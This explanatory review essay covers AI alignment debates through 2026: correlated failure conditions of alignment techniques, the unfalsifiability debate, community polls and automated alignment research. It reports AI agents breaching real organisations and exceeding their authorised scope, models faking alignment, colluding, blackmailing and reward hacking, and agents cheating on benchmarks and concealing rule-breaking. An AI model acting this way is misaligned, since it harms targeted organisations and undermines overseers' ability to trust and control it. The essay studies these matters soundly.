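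Its supporters do not claim to need a complete theory of human values. In a note in the 2024 review, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, suggests that specifying which states are unsafe may be wiser than ranking every possible future. The review's compilers note that the checking is often probabilistic and less strict than full formal verification. Such guarantees may be achievable for a power grid or a tank, but they would be much harder to produce for a system that does whatever its users ask.

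Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a safety proof may define safety too narrowly, and that a provably safe system may perform so much worse than its rivals that developers choose the rivals.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers don't trust any single safeguard enough to rely on it alone, so they combine several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. A nuclear power station, for instance, has reliable equipment, systems that monitor it, and emergency plans in case both fail. The 2023 index described the field as already drifting towards something similar, in which developers would combine a dozen methods that worked on weaker systems and hope for the best.

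This seems to let people with different theories work together, because each camp can contribute its own safeguard without anyone having to decide which theory is right. But it works only if the safeguards fail at different times.

Suppose two safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared premise that is false 5 per cent of the time, and both fail whenever it is false. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each independently has about a 5.3 per cent chance of failing for other reasons, which adds about 0.3 per cent to the overall rate at which both fail. The total is about 5.3 per cent, roughly five times what the company would expect if it assumed independence.

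A third safeguard that relies on the same premise would only reduce the figure to about 5.0 per cent. A less reliable safeguard, which fails 30 per cent of the time but for unrelated reasons, would help more, reducing the figure to about 1.6 per cent.

Dung and Mai tried to find out which alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions, then judged whether each condition gave each technique a serious chance of failing. They based these judgments on published research and ran no experiments.

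Three of the techniques are fairly easy to add to current training. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. In the second, another AI system rates the answers using rules that people have written. In the third, called weak-to-strong generalisation, developers use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, hoping the model will do better than the supervisor.

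The fourth technique is Christiano's iterated amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Representation engineering means finding the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening them. The last technique is Scientist AI, a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

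| Condition | Techniques that may fail under it, according to Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
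| AI systems collude with each other | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave generally | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

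They marked three further combinations as unclear because they could not tell whether debate would cost too much, or whether Scientist AI would fail because of extreme capability or because of collusion.

The techniques that developers can most easily combine are also the most likely to fail together. AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation share six of the seven conditions, and human ratings share five of those. This is partly because all three adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities. If the model learned to pretend before then, each technique could reward it for pretending. Representation engineering, iterated amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of the conditions. The first is cheap, but the other two are expensive, and Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better able to develop them than companies under competitive pressure.

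Some of the judgements are inconsistent. In their discussion, Dung and Mai describe systems made by iterated amplification as prone to both deception and collusion, but in their table they mark the technique as prone to neither. They call extreme capability a failure condition for Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table. They present the whole analysis as exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

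A more basic difficulty is that the table lists shared conditions but doesn't measure how often techniques fail together. Two techniques might share five conditions that almost never occur, while another pair shares one that is nearly certain. To calculate the risk, a company would need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it. The study also leaves out monitoring and tests of finished models, which developers rely on heavily, so a real set of safeguards may be more varied than the table suggests.

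Still, the exercise shows how stated premises can be useful to people who do not accept them. Someone who thinks debate is hopeless can still tell a company that debate, like human ratings, depends on judging being easier than answering. The x-risk sheets had authors tick a box if their work rested on strong assumptions. To be useful in this way, authors would have to name those assumptions in shared terms. Dung and Mai want authors who list a new technique's limitations to check whether other techniques share them.

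Their most hopeful finding is about combining debate with representation engineering. In their table, the two share only one condition, because debate might expose a model that is pretending, while representation engineering does not depend on a human judge or on AI systems refusing to collude. Reis and La Cava proposed more broadly in 2026 that researchers combine behavioural and representational approaches to alignment. Such a combination could be valuable even if neither camp persuades the other, provided the two approaches fail for different reasons.

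Nobody has shown that debate works as part of training a leading model, and the two techniques would still share the risk that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. Six of the seven techniques have this weakness, so a company could use all six and still be relying on the single assumption that good behaviour will carry over.

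## 2026: Whether evidence from stronger AI systems has brought the camps together

In 2022 researchers could do little more than argue about whether good behaviour would carry over to more dangerous situations. Jorgensen wrote then that experiments might never decide between the camps, because nobody had a system close enough to the ones they worried about. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations, and OpenAI had shelved a model because of how it behaved in tests. The camps could all look at this evidence but still disagreed about what it meant.

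### What AI systems did

The July attack on Hugging Face was one of several such cases. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that three Anthropic models had got into real organisations because of mistakes in the test setup. The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in a simulation when it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's filters against hacking switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

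OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which makes it harder to catch a dangerous plan by reading that reasoning. Reuters (September 2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

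Researchers therefore have some of the direct access that Shimi said they lacked, since they can study agents that exceed their instructions and do real damage. But none of these agents was a superintelligence, so the evidence still bears on the question that divides the camps only if the transfer premise holds.

Dana and Emil's estimates suggest that failures like these should most alarm people who think today's systems are a good guide to tomorrow's. A failed test on current systems removed nearly all of Dana's confidence in a method but barely changed Emil's. Someone who says that present systems reveal almost nothing about superintelligence can't also treat their misbehaviour as strong confirmation of his fears.

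### Grounds for reassurance

Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* describes researchers who had become much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control. In January, David Dalrymple, who drew up the thirteen problems used in the annual reviews, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

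The midpoint of Dalrymple's estimate fell from 45 to 6.5 per cent, a factor of about seven. The median forecast among the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study fell by a factor of only 1.25 over two months of debate. Dalrymple isn't representative, because an article about changed minds was bound to feature someone like him. But watching real models develop can evidently change an expert's estimate much more than two months of debate changed the estimates of most of that group.

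Part of the reassurance comes from how developers now build AI. In 2019 prominent researchers were debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values, because the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulations. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have a fair idea of what people mean by "harmful" before anyone trains them to avoid harm. This deals with the worry that AI would not understand us, but it does less to settle what AI will want, since a system could understand honesty and still deceive people.

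Garriga-Alonso also argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models are so expensive, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only somewhat better than their predecessors. Shah and colleagues had assumed this sort of continuity in their plan for Google DeepMind, and Garriga-Alonso thinks we have observed it.

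Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. But he says they are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, also considers supervising systems smarter than people the crucial untested problem. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for this kind of supervision had worked better than he expected, but he still thinks a lot will break once models are far beyond human ability.

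Garriga-Alonso and Leike could agree about every model tested so far and still disagree about whether the hardest part is over. Jorgensen described the same situation when models were much weaker.

### Counting the people who work on superintelligence

In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA*, a forum post claiming that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. As exceptions they listed the Alignment Research Center, some researchers at Google DeepMind, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, and a few academics and independent researchers. They considered most other safety research indirect, including testing what models can do, policy work, and methods for controlling models that might be misaligned. Nguyen and Barnett work on AI safety but not on alignment, and they didn't say whether this balance was a mistake.

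One reply estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. Its writer included research on supervising capable models, on their inner workings, and on whether a model that learns to be honest in one setting will be honest in another. The writer expected many of the lessons to carry over to superintelligence. Nguyen and Barnett knew of this research but left much of it out because its connection to superintelligence is debatable. Estimates of the field's size therefore depend partly on the transfer premise, which makes it harder for a foundation to tell which work is neglected.

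Another commenter complained that the list seemed to exclude any research involving today's leading models. Someone else said the likely reasoning was that a method may work now only because the model is weak, and that people who want results on current models will be drawn to such methods. Yet the list included work on debate, which one reader said was clearly not meant to work at every level of ability.

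The same reader asked whether "superintelligent alignment" meant finding methods that would work on AI of any capability or only on the earliest superintelligent systems. The narrower task may be much easier, and it might be enough if those early systems had time to work out how to align their successors. This distinction is helpful for someone like Emil, who could doubt that today's experiments are evidence about an AI vastly smarter than people but accept that they are some evidence about one slightly smarter.

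Some participants looked to the history of science. One claimed that nearly every science had grown through trial and error guided by partial understanding, with deep theory arriving later. Others cited general relativity, which Einstein derived largely from principles, and stealth aircraft, whose carefully calculated shape did far more to hide them from radar than absorbent materials did. Participants then argued about how much theory physicists had when they built the first nuclear piles. Such examples can show that either route is possible, but designers whose aircraft shows up on radar can try again. One commenter accepted that theory without experiments has a poor record, but still preferred it to an experiment that requires building the thing that kills us.

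### Whether any observation could count against the pessimists

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. They were responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in whether this argument is right, because they co-founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

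In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence that AI already has "alien drives". The list includes Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, another Claude model regularly cheating on programming tasks, ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues accept that all this happened but consider every item distinctly human, because people blackmail, cheat and flatter each other, and Hitler was a person.

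Neither side defines "alien" or "human" precisely enough for others to classify a new incident. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to learn how a test's scorer worked. A pessimist could see this as the alien pursuit of a goal that no person had set, while Barnett and colleagues could compare the agents to pupils who break into the staff room to look at the mark scheme.

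They also object to the claim that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI wants. They argue that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we shouldn't believe that without a specific reason. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the colleague, unlike the AI, hasn't been repeatedly trained to seem generous.

Still, if Yudkowsky and Soares count the six cases as evidence for their theory, they have to accept that finding no serious failures would have been evidence against it, perhaps strong evidence. Suppose someone thinks "alien drives" and "easy to make nice" are equally likely. She expects researchers to catch a serious failure within a year with probability 0.95 if AI has alien drives, and 0.6 if it is easy to make nice. A failure would then raise her belief in alien drives from 50 to 61 per cent, while a year without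 one would lower it to 11 per cent. That would make the theory falsifiable after all, though Yudkowsky and Soares would need to say beforehand what they expect to see.

The two sides also disagree about whether people get the AI they train for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, and argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns during her life. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so they think upbringing is a better comparison. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Researchers could study this disagreement experimentally, unlike the one over aliens, by training a model on certain values and measuring how closely it keeps to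 them in unfamiliar situations.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum made two replies that hold up fairly well. One reader argued that some dangerous strategies may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from weaker ones isn't reassuring. The same reader added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. The other reply was that an AI need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

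A theory about superintelligence can be true even if nobody can test it safely, so calling it unfalsifiable doesn't show that it is wrong. The charge is a stronger objection to the claim that present failures look just as the theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks were those with direct precedents in existing systems, and gave flattery and reward hacking as examples. By their own standard, they should now include attacks on companies by large groups of agents.

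### What the polls could measure

Staff at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, had met people with very different ideas of what the alignment community believed, so they tried to find out. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) put a first set of questions to forum users in June, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*. The follow-up in July, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, also included a panel of researchers.

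CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports how a panel and forum users rated statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The 14 panelists, who included Scott Alexander, David Manheim of the MTAIR project and Jeff Sebo of New York University, rated 14 statements privately. Forum users rated the same statements and one more, casting 1,444 votes.

Forum users were fairly confident that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine a model's inner workings, with 84 per cent agreeing. The panel was divided. Its average answer was +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6, which is about what we would see if half the panel had answered +3 and the other half −2. Some panellists said the answer depended on details, such as how strongly training pushed the model to hide.

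The panel and the forum differed most over the statement that an extra dollar spent on "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, would do more good than one spent on existential risks. Forum users averaged −1.2 and the panel +1.2. But one reader counted about five panellists who mainly study animal welfare or digital minds, and at least two more with a special interest in suffering. CaML agreed that the panel leaned towards these interests, so the panel's answers do not show what alignment researchers in general think.

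A forum user named Vasco wanted to take part but did not know how to answer, because his view of some statements could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. For the statement "Benchmarks will become useless", he asked which benchmarks, by when, and how useless. He recommended making each question precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The organisers accepted the concern but thought more detail might put people off. Another participant said they had changed an answer considerably after a comment showed they had misunderstood the question.

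CaML had defined some of its terms in footnotes, with mixed success. One statement was that most current evidence of misalignment comes from models role-playing a misaligned AI. A footnote defined role-playing as acting out a character suggested by the set-up, or misunderstanding the task, instead of having stable goals that persist across contexts. One respondent still called the question meaningless, on the grounds that language models only ever play roles. The definition at least suggests testing for role-playing by changing the set-up and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

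In another case, the voters disagreed less than their scores suggested. Some said that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, meaning that it does little compared with what is at stake. Others denied this, meaning that the community does more than the general public would. Both claims can be true, and CaML concluded that confusion over terms was adding to the disagreement, much as the two senses of "alignment" had in Cottier and Shah's diagram.

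A survey with a clearer question still found wide disagreement. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent, but individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. One critic thought the organisers had mostly invited people who already shared an outlook. If so, the whole field is probably even more divided.

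### Automated alignment researchers

AI companies can avoid some of these arguments by choosing problems that already have a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They wrote that alignment has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models could help align themselves.

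In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do alignment research on ten familiar problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed methods, and tested them by training a small model for about half an hour at a time. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

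Chen and colleagues measured each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. In the software example, the model left the tests alone in 70 attempts out of 100 before training and in 99 afterwards. Training therefore closed about 97 per cent of the gap (29 of 30 points).

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once and were scored by the geometric mean of their results, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.55, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.32. A method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

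On all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped with models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they improved behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when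 they chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating by agents in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. The agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, built training data to imitate the benchmark, or concealed that they had broken a rule. Agents assigned to fix alignment failures therefore sometimes showed such failures themselves, and the 2.4 per cent figure does not include any cheating that went undetected.

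A later version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably", and "well-characterized" states the paper's main premise. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks could measure and left out problems where people would struggle to tell whether an answer was right, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors.

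This makes it easier for a camp that rejects the benchmarks to accept the result as a conditional claim. The mathematicians could grant that if a benchmark captures what people care about, agents can now improve it quickly and cheaply. But they could also find the result worrying, because a large search is more likely to find a method that exploits a faulty measure. Suppose one method in a hundred teaches a model to hide a failure so well that the method beats every honest one on every test. A person who proposes a single method has a 1 per cent chance of choosing a bad one. A search through 150 methods has a 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent, chance of including at least one bad method, and if it does, it will select a bad one.

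The models in the main experiments were small, so they were probably poor at hiding anything, and the unseen benchmark was a sensible precaution. But the small size and the unseen benchmark would give less reassurance about a system that could recognise tests in general. Anthropic acknowledges that such audits are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and that nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

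Agents might help the mathematicians more directly by searching for proofs, since a computer can check a proof without a benchmark. People would still have to choose the definitions, and the camps disagree about those too.

### Whether alignment research does any good

Ngo rejects automating alignment research altogether. In *What just happened?*, he argues that making models better at alignment research is very similar to making them better at AI research in general. He suggests that if companies had automated alignment research a few years earlier, the agents doing it could easily have invented the reasoning models that have since made AI much more capable.

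This is part of Ngo's broader argument that "alignment research" is no longer reliably good for the world. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked researchers to show that their work improved safety more than it improved general capability. Ngo thinks the field failed that test for a decade while convincing itself otherwise.

Ngo's main example is training language models on human feedback. Some alignment researchers saw this as a step towards supervising systems more capable than people, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without this training. According to Ngo, people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who described their work as alignment all enlarged their language models first, then added human feedback, and mostly never took the next step in supervision.

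Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo finds that hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own comparison of the two methods, but neither of them can test what would have happened.

Ngo is particularly critical of the "overhang" argument that making an easy advance now is safer because postponing it would make later progress more sudden. He points out that safety researchers have used this argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness of what AI can do, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. If they speed up everything, nothing is left to limit progress. He compares them to investors who believe the market is in a bubble but trust themselves to sell just before it bursts.

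He thinks people who show "pessimization", his word for the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals, should not be trusted with great power. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad overall. He wants individuals to state publicly the beliefs their decisions depend on and to admit it when events prove them wrong. For example, a researcher might join a company because she believes it will stay behind its rivals. If she says so publicly and the company later takes the lead, her colleagues can ask her what has changed.

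A researcher from a Prague group that studies alignment in complex systems replied that nobody gets credit for restraint. By his account, the group noticed several ways to make language models more capable in 2023, kept quiet about them and worked on theory instead. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo had praised Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI on principle, but the researcher argued that someone who saw the problem early enough not to join would never have become well known. He also doubted that most people could keep making such sacrifices without their beliefs shifting to justify an easier path. Ngo answered that he was mainly trying to reach a few potential leaders, and that a small community that rewarded restraint could be far more effective in the long run.

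The researcher who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced models objected that Ngo's standards would hold science back, for instance by restricting which questions people may ask. Ngo said he wanted no such restrictions. He supports experiments that try to explain something surprising, even if the results could also improve capabilities, but is wary of work that tests only whether a method helps in the short term.

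They then disagreed more specifically about a plan the Anthropic researcher outlined, which proceeds one generation of AI at a time and requires, among other things, that no generation successfully takes over. Ngo objected that this gives no warning, because a company can believe the plan is working until the moment it fails. He suggested asking whether an AI gains more power on its own behalf than people gain by using it, though he conceded that this would be hard to define.

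The Anthropic researcher later tried to restate Ngo's position. As he understood it, even useful safety research can do harm by lending credibility to everything else companies do in the name of AI safety. A better experiment would not answer that objection, because the objection is about how research affects institutions. The two agreed to continue the discussion in person.

### Agreement on pacing

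People who disagree about these questions can still want AI companies to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. ANI reported that Sam Altman had agreed and had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had suggested the whole industry did not need to slow down (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

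People can support this without sharing a theory, as with the joint statement of November 2025. Slower progress gives someone with Garriga-Alonso's views more time to learn from each failure and gives the mathematicians more time to find a theory.

Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but only if companies make their systems millions of times safer, which he thinks they won't do unless governments require it. Greenblatt similarly estimates that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent if governments coordinated and the world invested heavily in safety.

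The premises matter again when someone has to decide how long a pause should last. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Suppose Dana and Emil both supported the pause, and an independent evaluator then reports that a new safeguard has passed every test. Both believe the report, but Dana is ready to resume training, while Emil wants to keep waiting.

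The open letter of 2023 avoided this problem by asking for a pause of at least six months. Anyone can check whether six months have passed, but that doesn't show whether the systems have become safer. A company could instead publish, before it pauses, a list of the results that would persuade it to resume. Emil would probably still object to the list, but he could do so before the company had the results and a reason to defend them.
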